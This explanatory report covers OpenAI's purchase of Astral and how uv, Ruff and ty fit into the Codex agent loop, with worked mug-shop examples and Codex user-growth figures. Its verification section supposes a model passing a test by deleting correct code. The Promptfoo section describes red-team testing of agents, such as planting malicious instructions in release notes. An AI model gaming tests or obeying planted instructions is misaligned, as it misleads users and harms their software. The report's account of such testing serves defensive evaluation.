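# Astral's Python tools in OpenAI's plans for Codex

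## Coding agents and the Python tools they run

A coding agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, reads and edits a software project's files, runs commands and uses the results to decide what to do next. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent. In March 2026, OpenAI agreed to buy Astral, a small company that makes uv, Ruff and ty, with the aim of building these tools for the Python programming language into Codex. uv sets up the environment in which Python code runs, while Ruff and ty inspect the code without running it. How useful they are to an agent depends on how the agent works and how Python code goes wrong.

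### The agent loop

The model inside a coding agent takes in text and produces text, but it cannot open a file or start a program itself. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, runs its commands and returns their output. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Michael Bolin, 2026) describes the harness that OpenAI built for Codex.

A turn begins when a user types a request, such as to correct a wrong total on an invoice. The harness puts the request into a prompt with standing instructions for the model, a list of available tools, the rules on which folders commands may write to, and the name of the current folder. It sends the prompt to the model, which replies with either a message for the user or a tool call, a structured request for the harness to do something. Codex's default tool is the shell, which accepts a command like those a programmer types into a terminal,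 a folder to run it in and a time limit. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again.

When fixing a typical bug, the model uses its first few tool calls to list files and print their contents. It then edits the code and runs the program, and the harness adds the output to the prompt. If the output contains an error, the model usually makes another edit. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message instead of a tool call, and the harness then returns control to the user. A single turn can include hundreds of calls.

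Nothing in this loop tests whether the job is done. The turn ends when the model stops producing tool calls, and the code can still be broken at that point. All the model's information about the state of the code arrives as text, mostly from commands that the model itself called. A command that prints the file, the line and the fault is therefore much more useful for the next reply than one that prints nothing or four pages of log. Long output also fills the context window, the limit every model has on the amount of text in one query. The prompt grows with each call, and once the conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version.

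The shell commands run in a sandbox, an isolated space that limits which files and network connections they can reach. Bolin points out that the sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool. External tools that a user connects must provide their own safeguards.

### The forms in which OpenAI sells Codex

Codex is a family of products built around one harness. The command-line program came out in April 2025 and the web version in May (OpenAI, *Introducing upgrades to Codex*). Codex also has an extension for the code editor VS Code. A desktop app followed on 2 February 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI launches Codex app to bring its coding models*). In July, OpenAI turned that app into the new ChatGPT desktop app, which includes Codex, ordinary chat and an agent for office work (OpenAI, *Moving to the new ChatGPT desktop app*).

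According to OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan*, every ChatGPT plan includes Codex, even the free one, with usage limits that vary by plan. Codex Cloud, which runs tasks on computers that OpenAI manages, requires one of the more expensive plans or a business or education account. Programmers can also sign in with an OpenAI API key and pay for what they use.

For Python work, it matters whether the user runs the agent on a laptop or in the cloud. On a programmer's laptop, the agent finds whatever Python set-up other projects have left behind over the years. In the cloud, someone first has to equip the machine for the project.

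### Why Python code fails on another machine

An imaginary mug shop has a small Python program that writes its invoices. The program uses ReportLab, a package that produces PDF files. ReportLab is a dependency, which is a software package that a program needs to run. ReportLab needs Pillow, a package for handling images, so the program depends on Pillow too, although nobody at the shop chose it.

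A program's environment is the Python version and the installed packages that it runs with, for example Python 3.12 with ReportLab 4.2 and Pillow 10.4. Programmers usually give each project an environment in a folder of its own, so that an upgrade for one project does not break another. Copying the program to a second computer does not copy the environment, and there are several ways for the copy to fail:

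- The second computer has an older Python. Code that imports `tomllib`, a module for reading settings files, works on Python 3.11 and stops with an error on 3.10, which does not include it.
- A package is missing, and the program stops at the line that imports it.
- Two packages conflict. An environment holds one version of each package, so if ReportLab needed Pillow 9 or later and a label-printing package needed Pillow 8, no environment could satisfy both.
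- The packages are there in newer versions, and one of them has changed its behaviour.

A lockfile deals with the last of these. It records the exact version and checksum of every package a project uses. A checksum is a short code computed from a file's contents, and it reveals whether the file has been altered. The shop's settings might specify ReportLab 4 or later, which can install a different version in June than in March. The lockfile pins ReportLab to 4.2.2 and also pins Pillow to an exact version.

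When it launched uv, Astral called Python tooling "a low-confidence experience", in which setting up a project takes a lot of work and commands fail in confusing ways. Astral was promoting its own product, but few Python programmers would dispute the complaint. A coding agent can mistake an error caused by a badly set up machine for an error in the code, and may respond by rewriting lines that were correct.

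### Why many errors wait until a line runs

Python checks a file's grammar before running it, so a missing bracket prevents the program from starting. It checks very little else in advance. Python looks up each name, and the type of its value, only when it runs the line that uses the name. If a shop's program has `totl` instead of `total` in its refund code, it will print invoices normally and fail only when it processes the first refund.

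The direct way to find such a fault is with a test, which is code that runs part of the program on a known input and compares the result with the right answer. A test for the invoice program could be one line, `assert line_total(3, 5) == 15`, which fails unless three mugs at €5 come to €15. But somebody has to write the tests, and they only check the lines they run.

Static checks inspect code without running it, so they can cover lines that no test reaches. A linter is a static checker that looks for known bad patterns, such as the undefined name `totl` or an import that the file never uses. A type checker checks whether each value is used in a way that its type, such as text, number or list, allows. Each tool catches errors that the other would miss. In Astral's examples, a linter reports the unused import, and a type checker reports a whole number passed to a function that expects text.

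Type checkers get much of their information from annotations, labels that programmers add to state what kind of value a function takes. Python code runs without annotations, though SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI acquires open-source Python tooling startup Astral* (2026) incorrectly describes them as mandatory. Many older projects have few or none, which leaves a type checker with less to check against.

A formatter rewrites the layout of code to one fixed style, so that `total=quantity*price` becomes `total = quantity * price`. It doesn't find faults or change what the code does. Because every file has the same style, a reviewer who compares two versions sees only substantive changes.

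Linters, formatters and type checkers are normally deterministic, meaning they produce the same output every time they run on the same code with the same settings. A language model may produce different code when it is given the same request twice.

### Astral and its three tools

Ruff began in 2022 as a side project of the programmer Charlie Marsh. According to the investor Casey Aylward, in *Astral*, static checks on a large Python codebase had taken up an absurd amount of the team's time at Marsh's previous company, and Marsh believed that tools written in Rust could fix that. Rust is compiled to machine code ahead of time, and Rust programs usually run far faster than their Python equivalents. Aylward recalls early users planting errors in their own code because Ruff finished so quickly that they doubted it had done anything. Aylward's firm, Accel, had invested in the company and had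 every reason to tell the story well. But the podcast host Michael Kennedy describes a similar experience in Talk Python's *Astral joins OpenAI* (2026). He recalls running Ruff on 100,000 lines of Python, seeing it finish at once and assuming that it was broken.

Marsh founded Astral in late 2022. The company announced its plans in April 2023, when it had three people and $4 million from a first funding round led by Accel. In that launch post, Astral promised to keep its tools free and open source and to earn money from paid services on top of them. When it announced its sale to OpenAI, Astral disclosed that Accel had also led its second round and that Andreessen Horowitz, another venture capital firm, had led its third. Its first paid service was pyx, a hosted store for companies' private packages. Pyx had a small number of customers by the time of the purchase, and Astral is now winding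 it down.

Ruff gained a formatter, uv came out in early 2024, and ty reached version 1.0 on 1 December 2026. Astral writes all three in Rust and publishes them, Vervloesem (2026), in *Presto Python*, notes, under the MIT and Apache 2.0 licences, which let anyone use and change the code. In a line each:

- **uv** installs Python and a project's packages, keeps the lockfile and runs programs in the right environment. Astral's *uv* documentation offers it as a replacement for pip (which installs packages), virtualenv (which creates environments), pyenv (which manages Python versions), poetry and others.
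- **Ruff** is a linter and formatter that can take the place of the linter Flake8, the formatter Black, the import sorter isort and several smaller tools, according to Astral.
- **ty** is a type checker, and also a language server, a long-running program that answers an editor's questions about code and updates its answers after each edit. Marsh (2026), in *ty 1.0*, presents it as an alternative to the older checkers mypy and Pyright, and to Pyrefly, a newer rival from Meta.

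### One bug fix, with all three tools

Suppose the mug shop's invoice for three mugs at €5 shows 33333 where it should show 15. The function involved is short:

```python
def line_total(quantity: int, price: int) -> int:
    return quantity * price
```

The program takes the quantity from an exported spreadsheet, and Python reads such files as text. Multiplying the text "3" by the number 5 gives "33333", the text repeated five times, without an error. The label `int`, for a whole number, does not prevent this because Python does not enforce annotations when it runs the code.

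The owner describes the incorrect invoice to Codex. The model makes a few calls to print the project's files, then issues the command `uv run pytest`. pytest is a common program for running tests, and `uv run` first updates the environment to match the lockfile, so that missing packages don't affect the result. The existing test passes because it supplies actual numbers. The model then writes a second test that reads its quantity from a spreadsheet file. This test fails, which reproduces the bug.

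The repair is to convert the text into a number at the point where the program reads it. The model's first attempt also imported a module for searching text, which the final version does not need. The command `uvx ruff check --fix` deletes the leftover import, and `uvx ruff format` tidies the layout. (`uvx` runs a tool without adding it to the project.)

The model next calls for `uvx ty check`, which prints one diagnostic, a message that locates a problem in the code and describes it. The problem is in `refunds.py`, which the owner never mentioned and no test covers. A clerk types in the number of mugs returned, and Python also receives typed input as text, so every refund of three mugs would have come out as 33333 too. The model makes the same conversion there and calls for `uvx ty check` and `uv run pytest` again. Neither reports an error, and the model ends its turn with a message to the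 owner.

Another run could take these steps in a different order. If the model had started with ty, it would have had a single list of both faults before it wrote a test. It could also have skipped ty and left the refunds broken, because the model chooses which commands to run unless the user or a project instruction file, such as AGENTS.md, specifies them.

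## What OpenAI announced in March 2026, and how fast Codex was growing

The mug shop's bug fix did not depend on any deal between OpenAI and Astral, because any agent that can use a shell can run the three tools. The purchase therefore matters for what else OpenAI does with the tools, and OpenAI has published only a short account of its plans.

### The statement of 19 March

OpenAI (2026) announced the purchase on 19 March in a post of about a page, with quotations from Charlie Marsh and the leader of Codex, Thibault Sottiaux. OpenAI promised that after the deal closed, Astral's team would join the Codex team and OpenAI would keep supporting uv, Ruff and ty as open-source projects. Near the top of the post, OpenAI wrote that it "plans to support" Astral's products, and further down that it will. It did not say for how long, or how many people would work on them. Marsh added that Astral would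 keep developing the tools as part of Codex.

OpenAI was vaguer about connecting the tools to Codex. It first said that integration "will enable AI agents to work more directly" with the tools programmers already use, but by the end of the post it planned only to "explore deeper integrations" over time, which does not commit it to building any. It named no feature or date, and did not explain what Codex would do with uv that it could not already do by running a command. "Deeper integrations" could mean anything from installing ty on every Codex Cloud machine to training the model on ty's output. OpenAI was more definite about its general aim, which is for Codex to help with a software project from planning to maintenance.

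### The price and the closing date

OpenAI did not disclose the price. On the day of the announcement, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Acquire Startup Astral, Expanding Push Into Coding* (2026) noted that the deal had not yet closed. It still needed regulatory approval, and OpenAI said the two companies would remain separate and independent until then.

The best evidence for the closing date is Marsh's interview with Talk Python, recorded on 2 June. He said the team had joined OpenAI about a month earlier. He also said he began writing a charter for the team in his second week there, and that the team had spent the past two weeks planning, which fits an arrival around the start of May. The team was to join only after the closing, so the deal had presumably closed by then. Marsh's recollection is not reliable enough to give a more exact date, because he first placed the March announcement in April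 in the same interview.

### Marsh's account of why OpenAI was interested

Kennedy, the podcast's host, asked Marsh which tool OpenAI had wanted most. Marsh did not pick one. He began with OpenAI's own programmers, who write a lot of Python and Rust and use Astral's tools heavily. Astral writes its Python tools in Rust, so its work involves both languages. If the team finds that uv is slow or awkward on OpenAI's largest projects, it can fix the problem for OpenAI and every other uv user. ty stood to gain in a similar way. Astral had been testing it mostly on the moderately large codebase of pyx, its paid package store. OpenAI has far more Python code, in styles that differ between its research and product teams.

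OpenAI did not mention its own use of the tools in the March statement, but that use could benefit the company even if it never built a new feature for Codex's customers.

Another of Marsh's reasons concerns agents directly. Before the sale, Astral had been thinking about how its tools should change now that many of its users build software with agents. Marsh believed the answer would be easier to find if the same people could design the model, the harness and the tools together. For example, an independent toolmaker can reword a diagnostic so that a model is more likely to interpret it correctly, but it cannot make Codex's harness run the checker after every edit or train the model to act on the result. OpenAI can now do all three and measure whether the combination works better. Marsh did not describe any such feature, though. He spoke of questions the two teams wanted to explore, much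 as OpenAI had in March.

He also thought that OpenAI respected what a small team had achieved and expected it to do more on a larger platform. The move also gave Astral more freedom. As an independent company, it had to choose projects that fitted its commercial plans, and it worked almost entirely on Python. At OpenAI it could try tools for other languages. By early June the team had set its goals for the next two months. Marsh said most of them were further work on the existing open-source tools, and some were experiments Astral would not have attempted on its own.

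Kennedy's own theory was that a tool that parses code could help agents understand a project's structure better than grep, the text-search program they often use to find their way around. Marsh did not take up the idea. Kennedy also noted that Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival in coding agents, had already bought Bun, which installs packages and runs programs for JavaScript.

Marsh had sold his company to OpenAI and was working there when he gave this account, so he had good reason to describe the deal favorably. He was also one of the few people who knew what the two sides had discussed.

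### What the March growth figures imply

The statement also reported that Codex had more than 2 million weekly active users, and that its users had tripled and usage had grown fivefold since the start of the year. According to Fast Company's *Inside OpenAI’s fast-growing Codex* (2026), OpenAI measures usage in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes.

Dividing 2 million by three gives about 0.67 million users in January. If usage grew fivefold while the number of users tripled, usage per user grew by a factor of about 1.7 (5/3). The average user may not have got 1.7 times as much work done, because a model that makes forty tool calls to fix a bug normally uses more tokens than one that reaches the same fix in ten.

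The multiples are also approximate. Fast Company had already published the same pair, three times the users and five times the usage, on 27 February. A few days later, *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million* (Kahn, 2026) reported that 1.6 million people were using Codex each week, more than three times as many as before the release of a new model in early February. That puts the starting point at a little over 0.5 million at most, and 2 million would be almost four times that. OpenAI may have rounded down in March or repeated a multiple that was three weeks old.

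Several sources give a figure of 0.6 million for the start of the year, including *被骂了一年的Codex，怎么突然爆了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅. The figure is close to the result of the division, but its origin is unclear. Digital Applied (2026) noted in May that OpenAI had not linked the number to any announcement of its own.

Later statements give a looser range. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, an OpenAI paper by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), found that weekly users grew more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June. Since OpenAI counted about 5 million at the start of June, there were at most about 1 million at the start of January. 董 reported in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万* that Sottiaux also put the number below 1 million in February. That is hard to reconcile with Digital Applied's own timeline, which has Codex passing 1 million weekly users on 2 February.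 The January figure was most likely between 0.5 and 0.8 million, so 0.6 million is a fair estimate, though OpenAI has not confirmed it.

### The user count from spring to autumn

In June, OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported more than 5 million weekly users. OpenAI's later totals appear in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026) and in two Chinese reports, 虎嗅's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026) and IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). The IT之家 report covers OpenAI's developer conference at the end of September.

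| Date in 2026 | Weekly active users | Products in the count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early March | over 1.6 million | Codex | Kahn |
| 19 March | over 2 million | Codex | OpenAI |
| 8 April | 3 million | Codex | Digital Applied |
| 21 April | over 4 million | Codex | Digital Applied |
| 2 June | over 5 million | Codex | OpenAI |
| 12 July | 6 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work | 董 |
| 21 July | 10 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work | The Next Web |
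| About 21 August | about 20 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work | 虎嗅 |
| End of September | over 35 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work | IT之家 |

OpenAI's user counts from before and after 9 July cover different products, so they can't be combined to show how fast Codex grew. On that day OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, its agent for office work, and from then on it counted the users of both products together. The count had taken about six weeks to go from 5 to 6 million, and it then reached 10 million in nine days.

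People outside OpenAI can't separate ChatGPT Work users from Codex users in the later totals. 虎嗅 points out that in August Sottiaux described the 20 million as Codex users, while internal OpenAI data obtained by CNBC gave roughly the same number for the company's coding and office agents combined. At the September conference, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users. The 35 million who used the two agents are about 3% of that, so if another 3% tried ChatGPT Work, the agent total could double without any new programmers.

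Already in June, OpenAI estimated that about 20% of Codex's users were knowledge workers, such as people who prepare reports or analyse data, and that this group was growing more than three times as fast as the developers. That left roughly 4 million developers, some of whom work mainly in languages for which Astral makes no tools. But Codex may also write code for people who never look at it. Sottiaux told Kahn that code can automate other software, for instance by doing the calculations in a spreadsheet. If Codex does this with a short Python program, it needs a working Python environment on the user's machine.

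### Explanations for the growth

Most accounts of Codex's growth in early 2026 mention the desktop app and the new models. Fast Company thought the likely causes were GPT-5.2, released in December; GPT-5.3-Codex, released in early February; and the app, which had more than a million downloads within weeks. Constellation Research's *OpenAI touts broadening Codex usage with 5 million weekly active users* (2026) also credited the app, along with OpenAI's ability to offer Codex without restrictions. 虎嗅 also cited free usage allowances and an April update that let Codex operate other programs on the user's computer.

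These causes are hard to separate because several of them arrived together. A chart by Johnston and colleagues shows the Mac app launching at the same point as Codex opened to ChatGPT's two cheapest plans, Free and Go. Someone who first tried Codex that month might have come for the app, for the better model, or because it no longer cost anything extra.

In July, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and the new ChatGPT desktop app on the same day as ChatGPT Work. Use of its agents rose 2.5 times within a week. 鲍 named ChatGPT Work as the main cause in *OpenAI智能体用户突破1000万，ChatGPT Work发布后需求翻倍*. But OpenAI was also giving away a lot of computing. When the number of users reached 6 million, it suspended the five-hour usage limit for Plus, Business and Pro subscribers. It also reset everyone's usage allowance at each further million, according to 字母榜's *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026). The first 10,000 users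 who told OpenAI what they liked about the new model, or why they had switched to it, could receive $100 in Codex credits. Some of the growth may also have come from existing customers whom OpenAI had moved to the new app.

None of these accounts credits Astral. The purchase cannot have affected the March figures, because OpenAI published them on the day it announced the deal, about six weeks before Astral's team arrived. Astral's tools may have helped some users earlier, since Codex could already run uv and Ruff when a project needed them. But the user counts do not show which commands Codex ran, and rival agents could run the same ones. The growth is better understood as part of OpenAI's reason for buying Astral, since a company with a fast-growing coding agent has more to gain from good coding tools.

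An effect was possible from May onwards, but the changes in July would have hidden it in any total. Amplifying (2026) tracks how often the command-line version of Codex is downloaded from npm, a public store of software packages. From 30 April to 6 May, around the time Astral's team joined OpenAI, daily downloads jumped to between 30 and 50 times their usual level, then fell straight back. The jump could be mistaken for an effect of the team's arrival, but Amplifying attributes it to automated traffic, such as test servers that reinstall the program on every run, and leaves it out of its estimate of demand.

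### How reliable the figures are

Nearly all of these numbers come from OpenAI, which sells Codex. Constantin (2026) raised this objection to the paper by Johnston and colleagues in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*, and it applies equally to the user counts. The paper's six authors all list OpenAI as an affiliation, including two academics who worked on it as paid contractors. The Next Web adds that the July total of 10 million was an unaudited company estimate and does not show how many users pay. OpenAI also had an incentive to publish good news. Constellation Research saw the June figures as an attempt to win back attention from Anthropic while both companies were preparing to go public.

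Outside measures offer little help in checking OpenAI's claim. npm downloads count installations, many of them by machines, and miss people who use only the desktop app. The data firm TickerTrends estimated that Codex's annual revenue grew by 20.8% in the four weeks to 10 August, but 虎嗅 explains that it did so by estimating OpenAI's revenue from businesses and assuming that Codex accounts for 45% of it. Kahn reports that by early 2026, in invoices handled by the expense-management company Ramp, OpenAI's share of business spending on AI chatbots had dropped from almost 90% to about 35% in a year, while Anthropic's had climbed above 60%. The Ramp data do not refute OpenAI's claim, because a company can gain users while its share of a growing market shrinks, and chatbot invoices are a poor measure of how much a coding agent is used. They do show how much market share OpenAI was trying to recover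 when it bought Astral.

OpenAI probably did not invent the growth. Its counts from March to June form a steady series, and the baselines they imply roughly agree. The vagueness of "active" is a more serious weakness. 字母榜 complained in July that OpenAI had not explained what a person must do to count as an active user, or over what period. OpenAI's March and June statements do specify a week, but they don't define activity, so a person who asks Codex one short question might count the same as one who programs with it for forty hours.

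The paper by Johnston and colleagues reports that 60.3% of Codex turns in the week before 11 June used at least one external tool. The other 39.7% used none, so the model cannot have installed a package or checked a file with Ruff or ty during those turns.

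## The stages of software work OpenAI wants Codex to cover

OpenAI's March statement named five activities for Codex: planning changes, modifying code, running tools, verifying results and maintaining software over time. Upgrading a library, for example, involves all five. Tools can help far more with some of these activities than with others, and a Codex turn that uses no tools can still be useful because software work involves more than running commands.

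Suppose the mug shop now sells online, and its program has grown to 40,000 lines of Python in 300 files. The program gets postage prices from a made-up package called `parcelrates`. The owner asks Codex to move the program from version 2 of the package to version 3, which has breaking changes (changes that can stop code written for the old version from working). The function `get_rate` is now called `quote`, and it returns the price as a whole number of cents (650) instead of in euros (6.5).

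### Planning the change

The agent starts with the owner's request, the existing code and what it can learn about the new version. It has to produce a list of the places that need changing, an order for the work and any questions the owner must answer first. No program can test a plan, though a person can approve it. Anyone can count the files that the agent had to change but had not listed, but only after the work is done.

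The model reads the release notes for `parcelrates` 3, searches the code for `parcelrates.get_rate` and finds 13 calls. It then issues a uv command to install version 3, but uv reports that no set of versions fits, because the project holds its label-printing package at version 4, which needs `parcelrates` 2. Version 5 of the label package accepts the new `parcelrates` but prints on larger labels. The model can find this in the package's documentation, but it can't tell which labels are in the printer or whether the owner minds buying others, so it asks. The owner agrees to the larger labels.

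### Modifying the code

The agent produces a set of edits from the plan and the files it lists. The edits should do what the plan described and change nothing else. Programmers can check this by reading the edits as a diff, a comparison that marks each added or deleted line.

Good design is harder to check. The model could divide by 100 everywhere the program gets a postage price, or it could write one function that calls `quote` and does the division, then use it throughout the program. Customers would notice no difference, but the single function will make the move to version 4 much easier. Neither Ruff nor ty will suggest it. Ruff only tidies the code at this stage, as it did in the invoice fix.

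### Running the tools

A command needs the right environment and returns a log and an exit code, a number that is zero if the program finished without reporting a failure. Success is easiest to judge at this stage. A run has succeeded if the command finished with the right packages installed, even if half the tests failed. It has gone wrong if the old `parcelrates` is still installed, because the results then come from a different program.

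uv does most of this work for the shop. It installs the new versions of both packages and starts the tests. The model also calls for ty, which reports an error in a file that the search had missed. The file imports `get_rate` under a shorter name, and version 3 contains no function called `get_rate`. The model corrects this fourteenth call.

### Verifying the result

The agent now has to show that the shop still charges the correct postage. Working from the original request and the tools' output, it should produce evidence, usually passing tests that include at least one new test for the changed behaviour. The strength of this evidence depends on the quality of the tests.

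The shop's tests don't contact a real carrier. They replace the package with a stand-in that always returns 6.5, and check that three mugs at €5 plus postage come to €21.50. After the upgrade this test fails with a total of €15.065, because the new code divides 6.5 by 100. The new code is right and the test is out of date, since version 3 would have returned 650. The model can make the test pass either by changing the stand-in to return 650 or by deleting the division. If it deletes the division, the shop will charge the next customer €665 for three mugs plus postage.

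pytest reports the same success after either repair. ty reports nothing, because Python's typing rules accept a whole number wherever a function expects a decimal one. To choose correctly, the model has to go back to the release notes, or somebody has to request a real price for a real parcel.

OpenAI's *Scaling Codex to enterprises worldwide* (2026) reports that the airline Virgin Atlantic uses Codex to increase its test coverage, the share of its code that its tests run. More coverage would not have helped the mug shop, because its test already runs the line with the division.

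### Maintaining the software

A Codex turn ends within minutes or hours, but maintenance lasts as long as the program does. A security warning about a package or a complaint from a customer, for example, can come up at any time, and the agent then has to make another small change, which takes it through the other four activities again. Nobody can tell on the day whether maintenance is going well. If a program runs for a year without a serious failure and its packages are still recent, its maintainers have probably done a good job, though they may have been lucky.

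The shop first needs to save the new lockfile with the code. Suppose `parcelrates` 3.0.1 later comes out with a security fix. One uv command updates the lockfile to the new version, the tests run again, and a person may only need to glance at the result. Somebody still has to notice the fix, decide how urgent it is and monitor orders once the new version is live.

### What Astral's tools leave open

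OpenAI's five activities don't include code review, in which a second person reads a change before the project accepts it, or deployment, which puts the new version into service. Most companies would count both as part of software work, and both fall within the development "lifecycle" that OpenAI wants Codex to cover.

| Work | Help from Astral's tools | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | uv finds out whether the wanted versions fit together | Whether the change is worth making, and how |
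| Modifying code | Ruff corrects small faults and layout | The design, and nearly all of the new code |
| Running tools | uv prepares the environment and starts the program | Access to private systems, and jobs that last for days |
| Verifying | Ruff and ty inspect the code; uv starts the tests | Whether the tests check the right thing |
| Maintaining | uv upgrades packages and records their versions | Noticing problems and deciding which are urgent |
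| Code review | Ruff's fixed style keeps layout changes out of the diff | Whether the project should accept the change |
| Deployment | uv can rebuild the same environment on a server | Releasing a version, watching it and withdrawing it |

Astral's tools therefore help most with running and verifying code, and with package upgrades, which are part of maintenance. Even there, OpenAI may not gain much by owning them. The programmer Simon Willison, a heavy user of uv, agrees that fast linting and type checking can improve an agent's code. But he was not convinced that building the tools into the agent would achieve much more than telling it when to run them (*Thoughts on OpenAI acquiring Astral and uv/ruff/ty*, Willison, 2026). The shop's upgrade is consistent with that doubt, since the model needed only ordinary commands.

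### Ona and long-running work

In 2026, OpenAI agreed to buy three other companies whose products relate to the gaps. None of the four purchase announcements mentions the other three companies, so a common plan can only be inferred from what the products do.

In June, OpenAI announced its purchase of Ona, which rents out cloud computers already set up for a software project. An agent can keep working on them after the programmer closes the laptop. OpenAI argued that the most valuable work for Codex now takes hours or days, and that large companies want to control where an agent runs, which passwords it can use and what record it leaves. With Ona, the agent works inside the customer's own cloud account, while OpenAI supplies the model and coordinates the work. uv can install Python packages on the machines Ona provides.

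Demand for this kind of service was growing before the sale. Ona said its customers' weekly agent sessions had grown thirteenfold since the start of the year, though it did not give the starting number. The deal closed on 10 August.

Ona's team is now part of OpenAI and is hiring. The job advertisement *Product Engineer, Ona* asks for engineers to build workflows for reviewing agents' changes and verifying fixes, and to make long jobs recover after a failure. The advertisement is evidence of what OpenAI wants to build, but the features may be some way off. If they arrive, Ona will cover part of review and verification as well as running.

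### Pierre, Pando and the storage of code

On 4 November, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would buy Pierre Computer Company, which makes tools for storing and reviewing code. The Codex app already used Pierre's Trees library to list a project's files and its Diffs library to display changed lines. Diffs also has an editing mode that lets reviewers correct lines as they read. These tools make a change easier to read, but the reader still has to decide whether it is right. In the mug shop's case, Diffs would show the owner that the model had deleted the division by 100, but the owner would have to know why that mattered.

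Pierre's paid service, Code Storage, keeps code and its history for other companies' apps. It uses Git, which most developers use to record versions of their code. One customer is Lovable, whose users describe a website in a few sentences and get a working one. According to Pierre's own figures, cited in *GitHub不堪重负！OpenAI收购替代品，A社原地自研，马斯克也要搞* (听雨, 2026), Lovable was creating more than 8 million new repositories (stored projects) a week in August. That is about 13 a second on average, and the peak was 250 a second. Pierre also says that Lovable's waiting time for code fell by about 70% with the service (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI to acquire developer tooling startup Pierre Computer*).

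OpenAI plans to bring Code Storage's features into Codex once the deal closes. As of 7 November, the deal had not closed and still needed regulatory approval. The companies did not disclose the terms.

OpenAI had run into the storage problem in its own work. With Codex, one engineer can have several changes under way at once, and each push (an upload of changes to the shared repository) triggers automated checks that download the code again. The old system slowed down, and some attempts to merge changes failed. GitHub, the Microsoft service where most open-source projects keep their code, has had to handle similar growth. Nesbitt (2026), in *This Week in Source Control*, relays figures of 1.4 billion commits (saved changes) in April and 7.4 billion in September.

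OpenAI's solution for its own code was Pando, described on 2 November in *Scaling Git at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026). Programmers and agents still use Git as before, but Pando replaces the server behind it. It stores each push as a file that never changes, and separately records which branch (line of development) the push updated. Two pushes can interfere with each other only if they update the same branch. For downloads, Pando sends the user's machine a list of these stored files, and the machine fetches them from a nearby cache, which has the needed file more than 99% of the time. The drawback is that someone who reads several branches together may get them as they stood at slightly different moments.

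Nesbitt, citing OpenAI's account, reports that the median push time fell by almost 80% and that Pando now serves all development in the company's main repository. OpenAI has kept Pando private but has contributed some improvements to Git.

How OpenAI built Pando is also evidence about the five activities. *OpenAI Pando* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for PyTorch users, reports that Pando went from design to live use in ten weeks and has carried live traffic since April. One engineer designed it, and a team of agents wrote the code. A person made the design decision to give up a consistent view across branches. OpenAI chose to publicise this project, so it may have gone better than most.

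### Promptfoo and the testing of agents

Promptfoo fits the pattern least well. On 9 March, ten days before the Astral announcement, OpenAI (2026) said it was buying Promptfoo for OpenAI Frontier, its platform for businesses that build and run AI "coworkers". The Promptfoo announcement did not mention Codex.

Promptfoo's software tests AI systems by sending them hostile input and recording whether they leak data, misuse their tools or obey instructions hidden in a document (prompt injection). Its founders, Webster and D'Angelo, write in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers have used it, and it is to remain open source. OpenAI announced that the purchase was subject to the usual closing conditions but gave no closing date.

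Such tests examine how an AI system behaves, so they would not find the mug shop's postage error, which is in code that contains no AI. They would become part of verification if the shop added a chatbot to answer customers. They could also check the coding agent itself, for example by planting a malicious instruction in the release notes it reads while planning. Passing would show that the agent ignored the instruction, but not that the upgrade was correct.

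The four companies OpenAI has bought add little that helps with planning, which still depends mostly on the model and the person giving it the task. They also add little for deployment. The Pierre announcement describes an ambition that extends to deploying code, but the products it lists store and display code. Ona helps companies deploy agents, which is different from deploying the software those agents write.

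### Anthropic's purchase of Bun

Anthropic's purchase of Bun in December 2025 looks similar, since Bun does much the same job for JavaScript as uv does for Python. Anthropic said the purchase would bring faster performance, better stability and new capabilities to users of its coding agent, Claude Code, and promised to keep Bun open source. But Anthropic already depended on Bun more directly than OpenAI depended on uv. The Decoder's *Anthropic brings Bun in-house, the runtime powering Claude Code’s $1B ARR* explains that Claude Code reaches its users as a Bun program, so a fault in Bun can stop the agent itself. Codex's command-line program is written in Rust and would still start if uv disappeared, although its Python work would suffer. Willison thought Anthropic mainly wanted to keep Bun maintained. He suspected that OpenAI also wanted Astral's Rust engineers, one of whom wrote ripgrep,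 a fast text-search program.

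## How uv builds the environment an agent's code runs in

When Codex runs `uv run pytest`, uv may first have to read the project file, choose a version of every package, record the choices in a lockfile, find or download Python, and install the packages. This takes time on a new machine, but later runs can skip most of the work because it is already done.

### The project file

A Python project states its needs in the file `pyproject.toml`. As Astral's *Project structure and files* explains, uv also uses this file to find the project's main folder. Some time after the upgrade to `parcelrates` 3, the mug shop's file might contain this:

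```toml
[project]
name = "mug-shop"
version = "1.0"
requires-python = ">=3.11"
dependencies = [
    "labels>=5",
    "tracking>=1",
    "parcelrates>=3",
    "reportlab>=4",
]
```

`labels` is the label-printing package, and `tracking` is a new package that lets customers follow their parcels. Both are imaginary, like `parcelrates`. The requirement `>=5` allows version 5 or later. When the agent adds a package with `uv add`, uv writes a lower limit like this by default.

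The file leaves most of the versions open and doesn't mention Pillow at all.

uv itself is still changing. Willison (2026) noted in July that version 0.12 had altered the set of files that `uv init` creates for a new project. A model trained on older examples may look for a `main.py` that is no longer there.

### Choosing the versions

Resolution is the search for one version of each package that satisfies every requirement, including those of the packages themselves. It can be extremely slow, because in the worst case a program has to try every combination of versions. According to Astral's *Resolver internals*, resolution is much easier in real projects, where uv can usually pick one version after another without going back and spends the longest time loading each package's list of requirements.

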